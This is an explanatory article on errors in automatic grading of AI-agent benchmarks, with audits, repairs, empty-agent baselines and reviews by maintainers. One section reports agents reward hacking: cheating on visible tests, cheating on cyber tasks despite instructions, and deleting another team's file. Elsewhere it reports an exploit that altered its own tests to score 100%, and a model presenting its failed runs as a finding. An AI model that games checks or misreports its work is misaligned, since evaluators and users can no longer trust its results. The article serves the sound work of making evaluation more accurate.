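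Pass rates fell on ten of the 28 tasks. In `overfull-hbox`, a broken build had left the check with nothing to compare the agent's work against, so it passed outputs that the repaired check rejects. In `query-optimize`, the tests required the agent to leave the database file unchanged, byte for byte, but the instruction didn't mention this until the maintainers added it.

The changes on these 28 tasks add about four points to a score averaged over all 89, but the effect varied by agent. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code gained the most, 12.1 points, and rose three places. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

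The order of the agents hardly changed. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.958. That could still mean that four of the 19 agents moved three places and twelve moved one. The two versions also share 61 unchanged tasks, which makes similar rankings likely whatever happened on the other 28. The result is reassuring for separating strong agents from weak ones, but less so for choosing between two agents a few points apart.

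The faults also distorted cost metrics. In an earlier conference abstract with the same main title, Buchanan, Linderman and Re examined the tokens that agents used in failed runs of the changed tasks. They found that 28.8% of these tokens went to work verified as solvable in version 2.1. Some of the apparent waste was therefore effort on tasks that agents could have passed under a fair test. That effort didn't necessarily produce correct solutions, since an agent can fail a solvable task.

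Version 2.1 still measures speed as well as skill. Where a time limit had been too tight, the maintainers generally allowed at least 1.5 times as long as the reference solution and the tests needed. Even so, more than half of the failed runs on the new version timed out. Moving the same OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points, and making the time limit 32 times as long closed most of that gap.

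Scores have since risen a lot. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in September 2026. The model failed about 11 tasks, so two or three remaining faults could account for a substantial share of its failures.

### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

τ-bench builds its reference database from the annotators' list of actions, so a mistake in that list makes the check reward the wrong behaviour. Amazon researchers Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task and found many such mistakes.

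In one airline task, a customer's flight is delayed. The airline's policy allows an agent to issue a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the reservation, and this customer wants to do neither. The annotators' list nevertheless has the agent issue a certificate for $150. An agent that followed the policy would leave the database unchanged and fail, while one that broke the policy by sending $150 would pass. The corrected list only looks up the customer and the reservation. (An agent that does nothing would now pass too.)

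Other lists included charging the wrong gift card, booking seats under the wrong passengers' names, or exchanging a product for the identical product, which the shop's policy forbids. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. They say the same problems remained in τ²-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tied at 70% on its airline section before Anthropic corrected it, perhaps partly because both had reached the limit.

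The researchers released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, and tested three models on both versions. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

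On the airline tasks, GPT-5 went from last place to first. It had originally trailed Claude by six points, or three tasks, so the old order may have been partly chance. But chance can't plausibly explain why GPT-5 gained 34 points while Qwen gained nine. Besides correcting wrong answer keys, the researchers added necessary details that were missing from the simulated customer's instructions, such as which of two credit cards to use, in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. These additions may have made the conversations easier as well as the scoring fairer.

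Correcting the tasks also changed the measured benefit of SABER, the researchers' own safeguard. SABER reminds an agent of the rules and asks the customer to confirm before any action that changes data. It raised GPT-5's score by 17.3 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3.1 on the corrected ones. Qwen's gain, however, rose from 14.0 points to 19.7. A developer deciding whether to ask customers for extra confirmations could reach opposite conclusions depending on which version of the tasks they used.

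*τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), excludes 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy, vague descriptions, or past dates that make the requested action impossible. The best score on the remaining 26 tasks is 83.1%, compared with 58.8% on all 50 in HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*. The 13 listed agents average 62.0% on the smaller set and 44.4% on the full one. If both sets of figures come from the same runs, the agents passed about a quarter of their attempts at the excluded tasks.

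The deleted tasks might have been harder than the others even with correct keys, so the increase of nearly 18 points isn't an estimate of how much the faults lowered scores. A set of 26 tasks is also small, so each task is worth almost four points.

τ³-bench, the successor to Yao and colleagues' benchmark, repairs the existing airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the changes come from Amazon's later audit, τ²-Bench Verified, and several from Anthropic. Companies that test their models on a benchmark have much more reason to look for tasks that wrongly fail their models than for tasks that wrongly pass them, so outside reviewers are most useful for finding wrongful passes.

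### CORE-Bench and two decimal places

The largest change in score was on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research by running its code. (CORE-Bench is unrelated to the CORE framework for scoring paths.) Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at the company then found several faults in the benchmark, and the score rose to 95% after repairs and a change of scaffold.

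One faulty check compared answers with "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". The agent's answer was correct to two decimal places. Accepting any answer within 0.01 would fix this case, but it would also accept 0.02 when the right answer is 0.012. It is safer to state the required number of decimal places in the task and round both numbers to that precision before comparing them.

Other tasks were ambiguous, and some had results that varied randomly between runs. Suppose a paper's code trains a model from a random starting point, and its accuracy is 96.1% on one run and 95.8% on the next. A check that accepts only 96.1% will fail an agent that ran the code correctly and got 95.8%. The check's author could run the reference solution many times and accept any result in the range it produces.

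Anthropic gives only the first and last scores, which don't show how much of the 53-point rise came from the repairs and how much from the less constrained scaffold. Separating the two would require scores for the old scaffold under the corrected grading and the new scaffold under the old grading. Either change could have had a large effect. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by 30 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and GPT-5 gained 34 points on τ-bench's airline tasks with the scaffold unchanged. The original 42% was clearly a poor measure of what the model could do, but grading errors may account for only part of the rise to 95%.

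### Thresholds that punished obedience

Anthropic also describes a fault in the time-horizon benchmark of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the check required a higher one. If the target was 0.80, an agent that stopped at exactly 0.80 failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going could pass.

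The repair can be as small as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", but the fault matters because it affects agents unequally. Anthropic says the fault penalised models like Claude for following instructions and gave better scores to models that didn't. A less obedient agent could therefore score far above an equally capable one. The effect on METR's results is unclear, because Anthropic published no scores from before and after a repair and its own models were among those penalised.

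### Repairs that wear out

A correct check can stop working when the website it depends on changes. Some of OSWorld's desktop tasks use live websites, and their checks look for particular elements in a page's code. Zhu and colleagues tested the 46 tasks in the Chrome section and found that website changes had broken 13 of them. They report that this understated the performance of an agent called UI-TARS by 28 percentage points in that section.

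But 13 of 46 is also 28%, so UI-TARS could have lost that much only if it completed all 13 broken tasks. Unless it did, the figure is better read as the most that the broken checks could have lowered any agent's score.

Storing copies of the software prevents only some breakage. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with fixed, pre-built environments, but its tasks could still use the internet, and 12 of them needed repair because something outside had changed. The maintainers now rerun the reference solution during review. If it no longer passes, the task is broken, and an agent's failure on it isn't evidence of poor ability. This test is easy to run and requires no judgement, but it can't detect a check that accepts the reference solution and rejects every other valid one.

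### WebArena Verified and its new blind spot

*WebArena Verified*, the most thorough attempt to show that fixed rules can be accurate, audited all 812 WebArena tasks. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly orders for "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the software's type-aware comparison converts these to full lower-case names.

Agents now reply in a structured form that states the kind of work they did (retrieving, changing or navigating), whether they succeeded, and any data they found. This prevents some false passes. Under the old rules, an agent asked to retrieve a figure could pass just by reaching the right page. It now fails if it reports that it only navigated. An agent that finds a task impossible can give a specific reason, such as a missing permission, instead of "N/A".

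On the one agent they tested, the creators found about 11% fewer false rejections, which could mean a relative reduction or a drop of 11 percentage points. The rules that Lù and colleagues compared with human verdicts on web tasks rejected about 44 of every 100 successful runs. A relative reduction of 11% would lower that to 39, and a drop of 11 percentage points would lower it to 33. Either would be an improvement, but most of the false rejections would remain. A result for one agent also can't show whether the repairs would change how agents rank.

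For tasks that involve navigating or changing a site, the new version inspects the traffic between the browser and the website. It checks details such as the addresses requested and the server's status codes, according to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*. A redesigned page doesn't break the check as long as the underlying requests stay the same. Researchers can also save the traffic and score a run later without restarting the website.

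But an agent can do the task without producing the browser traffic that a check looks for. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) describes Baya, an agent that writes a program from the user's request before it contacts the site. The program calls the site's functions directly instead of clicking through pages in the benchmark's browser. If the task is to create a forum post, Baya can create it, but the check would still fail the run because it looks for a particular form submission and response in the browser's traffic.

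In effect, this is a path check, because it tests how the agent changed the website. It was designed on the assumption that every agent would use the recorded browser. Chow and colleagues instead graded Baya with WebArena's older checks on replies and website content, using corrected reference answers. For tasks that end on a particular page, they asked the agent to report something found only there. They were choosing how to grade their own agent, and they don't count how many of its successes the traffic check would have rejected. But the mismatch follows from how the check works and would affect any agent that bypasses the recorded browser.

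Chow and colleagues also excluded 42 of the 623 tasks that use a single site (6.7%) because, even after the audit, they judged them too vague or impossible to complete reliably.

### Are careful rules enough?

ServiceNow's *Evaluation* says that exact matching has replaced model judges and that the new checks are stable when a site's interface changes. The repairs support part of this claim. Many of the faults were ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong gift card, too little memory or a number with too many digits, and correcting them did not require a model judge. On the two polyglot tasks in Terminal-Bench, better tests alone recovered most of the missing successes.

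Other repairs were judgment calls. Before version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench appeared, the Chinese AI company Z.ai released its own corrected version. Where an instruction and a test conflicted, Z.ai changed the instruction to state what the test required. The maintainers of 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, arguing that changing the instruction gives the agent part of the answer. Both approaches remove the contradiction, but the resulting tasks can differ in difficulty. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it couldn't view images, though some models can.

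Repairing a check can change the task. One WebArena task required the "full address" of each airport near Niagara Falls, which agents interpreted in different ways. The repaired version, described in ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, requires the name, state and postcode in separate fields. A program can now mark the answer reliably, but an agent no longer has to find the street.

A check that accepts several outcomes can still fail a valid one that its writers didn't anticipate. In one corrected τ-bench task, Cuadron and colleagues accept a new booking with 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags, where the original accepted only 0. If a later agent reaches a valid booking with some other total, the check will fail it, just as the old one failed agents that booked three bags.

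Audits also miss faults. Buchanan and colleagues' AI auditors flagged 20 of the 28 tasks that were finally repaired (71.4%), as well as 15 that the maintainers left unchanged. In a trial on 34 tasks from other benchmarks, people confirmed 12 of the auditors' 14 warnings but also found faults the auditors had missed, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers.

Careful rules therefore work well for the solutions their writers have seen, but new agents keep producing others. Benchmarks need continual revision as a result, and a score means little without its version number. "WebArena Verified Hard", for example, has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract and 258 in the online documentation. ServiceNow's program labels each result with a version number and digital fingerprints of the checking code and the tasks. If a later version changes only the check, researchers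 can apply it to older agents' saved traffic and replies, and compare those agents with new ones under the same rules.

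## Trials with agents that pass without doing the task

Measuring a check's errors usually means paying people to decide which runs succeeded. A cheaper way to find false acceptances is to run an agent that makes no attempt at the task and see what score it gets. The agent can stop at once, give the same reply every time, or fill its reply with every possible answer. Its true success rate is zero, so any score above zero consists of false acceptances. Setting p to 0 in the formula for observed scores leaves only f.

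Sometimes arithmetic is enough. An agent that declared failure on every OSWorld task would score 8.1%, because 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible.

These trials show which tasks have a gap in their checks, but not how much that gap raises real agents' scores. A real agent that fails a task has usually changed or said something wrong, which the check may catch.

### An empty agent on τ-bench

Zhu and colleagues tried two such agents on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark:

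| Agent | Airline tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Returns immediately without doing anything | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

The empty agent beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35% on the airline tasks. The empty agent passes some tasks because the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking and explains why it must refuse. The reference database for such a task is the same as the starting database, and the check often requires no particular text in the reply, so an agent that does nothing also passes.

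The second agent passes all of those tasks and a few more. The required text appears word for word in the database for 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, and substring matching ignores any other text in the reply. Zhu and colleagues mention a required text as short as "4", which almost any long reply would contain.

An empty agent also gets the same result every time it attempts a task, so it scores 38% even when τ-bench requires an agent to pass a task on several attempts in a row. An agent with a 70% chance of passing each attempt at every task would pass four in a row on only 24% of tasks.

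The 38% and 40% that Zhu and colleagues describe as overestimates of performance are better read as the most that a real agent could gain through these gaps, since an agent that checks the ticket and politely refuses has earned its pass. The total score doesn't show which kinds of task an agent passed. Suppose two agents each pass 30 of the 50 airline tasks. The first passes all 19 tasks that the empty agent passes, and 11 of the other 31. The second passes 11 of the 19 and 19 of the 31. Both score 60%, though the second is much better at tasks that require action. It makes more sense to report the two groups separately than to delete the 19 tasks, which are a useful test of whether an agent can refuse.

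The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, has the same weakness. Vaghasiya and colleagues reviewed 112 of its retail runs and found three false acceptances. In one, a customer wanted to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without using the return tool. The database did not change, and the run passed.

### Checks that stop short of the effect

CVE-Bench counted a log entry containing the word `SLEEP` as proof that an attack had taken effect, which inflated success rates by 32.5 points. Zhu and colleagues noticed the benchmark's other fault, in its forbidden-server test, because agents passed that test suspiciously often in trial runs. In their checklist, they tell benchmark authors to investigate such outliers, including agents that succeed only on difficult tasks.

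KernelBench tests programs for graphics processors by comparing their output with a reference on random inputs. The inputs varied in value but not in shape or in how memory stored them, so a program that failed on other shapes could still pass. For some functions, even varying the values tested nothing:

- The function relu(x − 2) returns zero whenever x is below 2. If all the random inputs are below 2, the right answer is always zero.
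- The function mean(softmax(x)) turns n numbers into n shares that add up to 1, then averages them. The right answer is always 1/n.

A program that computes neither function could produce both answers. To measure the effect on scores, Zhu and colleagues used the model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of submitted programs and write tests that would expose them. They checked the tests by hand and ran them on all the programs from an earlier project. The share of programs counted as correct had been about 31 percentage points too high.

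The KernelBench and CVE-Bench figures are stronger evidence of inflated scores than τ-bench's 38%, because they come from work that real agents submitted. They still apply only to those agents, since a weak test doesn't raise the score of a model that writes correct programs.

### Why WebArena is both too lenient and too strict

An agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of WebArena's tasks, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that the benchmark overstates performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. However, in the human re-grading by Lù and colleagues, WebArena's rules understated every agent's success.

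Both findings can be true because the errors fall on different tasks. WebArena tends to be lenient on impossible tasks, where its model judge accepts an empty reply, and on tasks with substring matching, where extra text doesn't count against the agent. The judge also passed an agent whose walking and driving times added up to 53 minutes when the reference was 63. WebArena tends to be strict on tasks with `exact_match`, where an agent fails if it names the right national park in a full sentence.

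Trials with an empty agent can't reveal checks that reject correct work, because an empty agent never completes the task. Dong and colleagues audited 150 failure verdicts on five benchmarks and found that 15.3% were wrong, but they didn't examine any passing runs, so their audit couldn't find wrong passes.

In Lù and colleagues' data, experts passed 42.3% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, while the rules passed 25.6%. Across all agents, 79% of the WebArena runs that the rules accepted were real successes. If that share holds for this agent, the rules made about 22 false rejections and five false acceptances per 100 runs, which left its score 17 points too low. At the same error rates, the errors would cancel out for an agent that truly completes about 15% of tasks, and a weaker agent's score would be too high.

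When the errors cancel out, the total is right but many individual verdicts are wrong. The errors also depend on an agent's habits. An agent that gives up easily gains points on impossible tasks, and one that writes full sentences loses points on exact matches.

### Capable agents find the gaps too

Unlike an empty agent, which passes by accident, a capable agent sometimes cheats, meaning it satisfies a check while defeating the task's purpose or breaking its rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammate's work, 33% of the agents cheated.

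How often agents cheat varies widely between models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

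These figures are not rates of false acceptance, because Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary, such as one that deleted a file another team was using when asked to free up disk space. They are still a reason to read the runs behind a good score. Gemini 3.8 Flash tied for first place in the desktop speed tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, at a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's cost. Nothing suggests that it cheated there, but a buyer attracted by the price would want to check.

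In cybersecurity tests, agents have cheated even when told not to. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security firm Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every run. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of tasks legitimately, so about 63% of passes were legitimate. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still had passes that involved cheating.

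Kouremetis contrasts this with the US standards institute NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of security tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kouremetis's headline rate of 37.1% is a share of passes, while NIST's 0.3% is a share of all logs. NIST also used transcripts collected for other purposes. People confirmed each case NIST counted, but NIST warns that its detection tool may have missed others.

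UK AISI likewise calls its results lower bounds, because the model that reviewed the agents' runs may have missed some cheating. Nobody had prompted the agents to cheat. According to The Decoder, every frontier model the institute tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action before taking it.

A fixed rule can count some kinds of cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. This requires no human or model reviewers, but the program can only detect the planted shortcuts.

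### Baselines that should score zero

The easiest remedy is to run a do-nothing agent before releasing a benchmark. This takes only the time to start each environment and run the check, because the agent needs no language model. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, had reported a result for a trivial agent.

*Anchor* (2026) describes this test on ERP-Bench, a set of 300 tasks in business software. On every task, the untouched starting state scored zero and the reference solution got full marks. Running both is important because a check that failed everything would also give zero to an agent that does nothing.

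A check that fails an agent for doing nothing might still pass one that does nine steps out of ten. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore also test official checks with near misses. On τ²-bench, they remove the last database change from an agent's run. For coding tasks, they drop one added line from the correct patch, and for command-line tasks, they cut the reference solution short or corrupt one of its output files.

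Testing with near misses takes more work than testing with an empty run. Each task needs a reference solution, and some altered versions may still be correct. If the missing line was only a comment, the patch should pass. Zhang and colleagues examine by hand every case where the official verdict contradicts the intended one.

### Looking for unwanted changes

A do-nothing agent never damages anything, so running one can't show whether a check would catch damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports a task on which all 32 runs passed, although four of them did damage. If one run in eight does damage, the chance of missing it is seven in eight with a single trial and about a third with eight trials. Testers therefore need to compare the whole state before and after each of many runs, which takes more work than running a do-nothing agent once.

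Comparing the whole state also produces false rejections, as Vaghasiya and colleagues found when they audited the Berkeley leaderboard for tool calls. In a set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the official check failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state didn't match. Some agents had left out a required action, but others failed over punctuation or fields unrelated to the request.

### Keeping the tests out of reach

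The worst false acceptances occur when an agent can alter its own test. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, because those benchmarks ran their tests in an environment the agent could modify. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could get the same score on SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, for a similar reason.

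*Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) proposes SplitBench, which keeps the expected answers on a trusted side that the agent can't reach. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must find the winning moves in a picture of a chessboard. SplitBench reads the agent's answer file and compares the moves with a list stored on the trusted side, without running any of the agent's code. When a test needs random inputs, SplitBench draws them from a seed so the agent can't predict them. SplitBench needs a separate checking program for every task, and each program can have its own faults.

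In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents try to make programs run faster and can use a public test while they work. A hidden check then runs the finished program on private inputs. For SU2, an airflow simulator, these include speeds and angles the agent hasn't seen. Honest agents can use the public test to check whether their program builds and gives correct outputs, so they don't have to guess what counts as success. A hidden test can still reject good work if it checks for something the instructions never mention, as many coding tests do.

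### When a stricter check makes the score worse

The customer in the earlier example wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. All of the following runs leave the database unchanged, so they all pass the original check. A stricter check could require the word "non-refundable" in the reply, and another could require a call to `get_booking`.

| Run | Did the task? | Original check | Word required | Call required |
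|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Calls `get_booking` and replies "This ticket is non-refundable." | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calls `get_booking` and replies "Your fare doesn't allow refunds." | Yes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Calls `get_trip_summary` and replies "This ticket is non-refundable." | Yes | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Looks nothing up and replies "I've refunded your non-refundable ticket." | No | Pass | Pass | Fail |

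Requiring both the word and the call removes the two false acceptances but rejects two of the three good runs.

The stricter check can make the score more or less accurate, depending on how often agents do each of these things. Suppose an agent handles 15 of 20 such requests properly and does nothing on the other five. The original check gives it 20 out of 20, which is five too high. If the stricter check catches all five failures but also rejects six good refusals because of their wording, it gives the agent nine, which is six too low, so its score is less accurate. A developer might still prefer the stricter check as a training reward, because false acceptances did more harm than false rejections in the training experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

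Vaghasiya and colleagues' own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, shows a similar pattern with real agents. A run must satisfy every required condition on the final state, and a model judge can't overrule a failed condition. Experts reviewed 420 runs, 70 for each of six models:

| Model | Passed by experts | Passed by Tool-Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66 | 62 |
| GLM-5 | 64 | 62 |
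| Kimi-K2.6 | 64 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 37 |

Tool-Veritas passed none of the 55 runs that the experts failed, but it rejected 19 that they passed. Its recall of about 95% is higher than that of most rules in earlier studies, but the wrong rejections were spread unevenly across models, which distorted comparisons. Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o mini grew from two tasks to eight, and its tie with MiniMax-M3 became a lead of four. Tool-Veritas may also still accept some failed runs, since a check that wrongly accepts 2% of them would accept none of 55 about a third of the time.

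Benchmark authors have a reason to make checks too strict, because a test that models fail looks more challenging. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, warns that authors can make a check so demanding that even experts' correct solutions fail. Its review found that nine of 168 runs had been wrongly marked as failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 faults in the checks for a set of software tasks, of which 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. One of those two gave full marks to a 134-line program that never ran the fluid simulation the task was about. The imbalance may partly arise because people investigate surprising failures more than passes.

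Zhang and colleagues instruct their check-writing software to make each comparison as loose as possible while still separating correct work from incorrect. For example, a check should look for the right type of error and ignore the exact wording of the message. Better evidence can also reduce both kinds of mistake at once. In the refund example, the environment could record whether the agent had seen the fare conditions, whichever tool it used. That would catch the empty agent without rejecting the one that called `get_trip_summary`.

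Authors need good runs as well as bad ones to find out whether a change has helped. *Accelerate Bench* tested its checks on 14 program variants, six valid and eight invalid, and the checks classified all 14 correctly. Valid variants are harder to supply because someone has to think of correct solutions that differ from the reference.

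## Professional review of work that passed

A check can measure exactly what its author intended and still pass work that a professional would reject. A patch may fix a bug and pass every test, but use variable names that nobody else on the project can follow. To find out how often this happens, researchers ask professionals in the same field whether they would accept the agents' work, then compare their answers with the automatic score.

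These reviewers judge whether a patch should be accepted, while the experts who re-graded web tasks only had to decide whether the agent did what the task asked. If a patch repairs the fault but uses confusing names, the tests are right to pass it, even if the project's maintainers (the developers who decide which changes to accept) would refuse it. A refusal therefore doesn't always mean that the check was wrong to pass the patch.

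### Fifteen patches, none ready to use

*Research Update* (2025) tries to reconcile two earlier results from METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, but experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. One possible explanation was that automatic scoring made agents look more useful than they were.

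The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, a JavaScript library called stdlib and a Python testing tool called Hypothesis. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all of the developers' hidden tests in 38% of attempts. The researchers then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and looked for anything that would stop the project from merging it into its code. All 15 patches, including the four that had passed the tests, had at least three kinds of problem.

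| Problem | Patches that passed the tests | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Too few tests written | 4 of 4 | 10 of 11 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Other faults in code quality | 2 of 4 | 7 of 11 |

Two of the tasks needed no documentation. In this small sample, passing the tests was a good sign that the code worked, but the other problems were about as common in work that passed as in work that failed.

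One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that a family emoji counts as one character even though a computer stores it as several. The agent's function passed all 26 tests, but it was longer than the developers' version, checked its inputs unnecessarily and didn't use a counting function that the library already had. The patch also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The researchers estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes. For the four patches that passed, the average estimate was 26 minutes, about a third of the time a developer needed for a whole task. An agent can therefore save time on a task even if nobody would accept its patch unchanged.

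Four passing patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If reviewers normally accepted half of such patches, they would still refuse all four one time in 16. The reviewers also worked for METR, not for the two projects. The agent had no instructions to write documentation. It did have instructions to run the project's formatting checks, but 11 of the 15 patches still had formatting or type errors.

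### Maintainers review patches that pass SWE-bench

A larger study, METR (2026), recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from people.

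The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, rejecting about 15 changes that their own projects had once approved. The researchers treat this as the ordinary inconsistency of code review and divide every agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. This is the earlier formula for correcting an observed score, with the maintainers as the check, r = 0.68 and f = 0, which assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. With only 47 patches, r could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score in this example between 43% and 63%.

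After the adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the agents' test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The result was similar under a more lenient standard, which counted any patch that the maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches reached roughly that level, but the agents' scores were still only about half their test scores.

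Maintainers gave one main reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others fixed it but broke something else. In both cases, the tests had falsely accepted the patch. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure.

The study also estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which each model would succeed half the time:

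| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Task length, judged by tests | Task length, judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The individual times are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the researchers had to extrapolate. But the maintainers saw differences between the last three models, even though these had almost the same number of passing patches. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Claude models'. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which barely shows in the number of passing patches.

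The study counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would refuse. That may be too harsh, since audits of SWE-bench have found tests that reject good patches. To check, METR had maintainers read 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They found one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The researchers didn't choose these patches at random, and one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. Correcting for the observed rate hardly changed the results.

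### How much depends on the reviewer?

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the study can't separate that person's taste from the project's standards or the difficulty of its tasks.

METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But human developers could usually revise their patches after comments from other developers, while each agent had one attempt. If a maintainer objected to a function's name, for example, an agent could probably change it and resubmit the patch, as a human developer would. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems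 with quality and conventions.

The acceptance rate also depends on how good the work has to be. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that rated AI models' work from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a manager could use it without edits. In late 2025, models reached 7 on about 65% of tasks, but their chance of reaching 9 ("superior") never exceeded 50% at any task length. A company that needs a usable internal memo and one that sells polished reports could reasonably make different decisions based on the same results.

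### Epoch AI grades its own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

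*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that graders marked the models' work by hand against the standards for Epoch's employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the listed requirements on average. Only a score of 100% would justify handing a task to a model, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if an employee had submitted it.

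In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A check for a completed experiment with a table of results might well have passed this work. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

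*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. None met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% under hand grading, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

A buyer who looked only at the index would have missed this difference. So would one who counted only accepted work, because neither model met the full standard on any task. Partial credit shows which model's work needs fewer repairs, although some requirements take far longer to fix than others. The 17-point difference also calls for caution, because it is worth less than two of the 11 equally weighted tasks.

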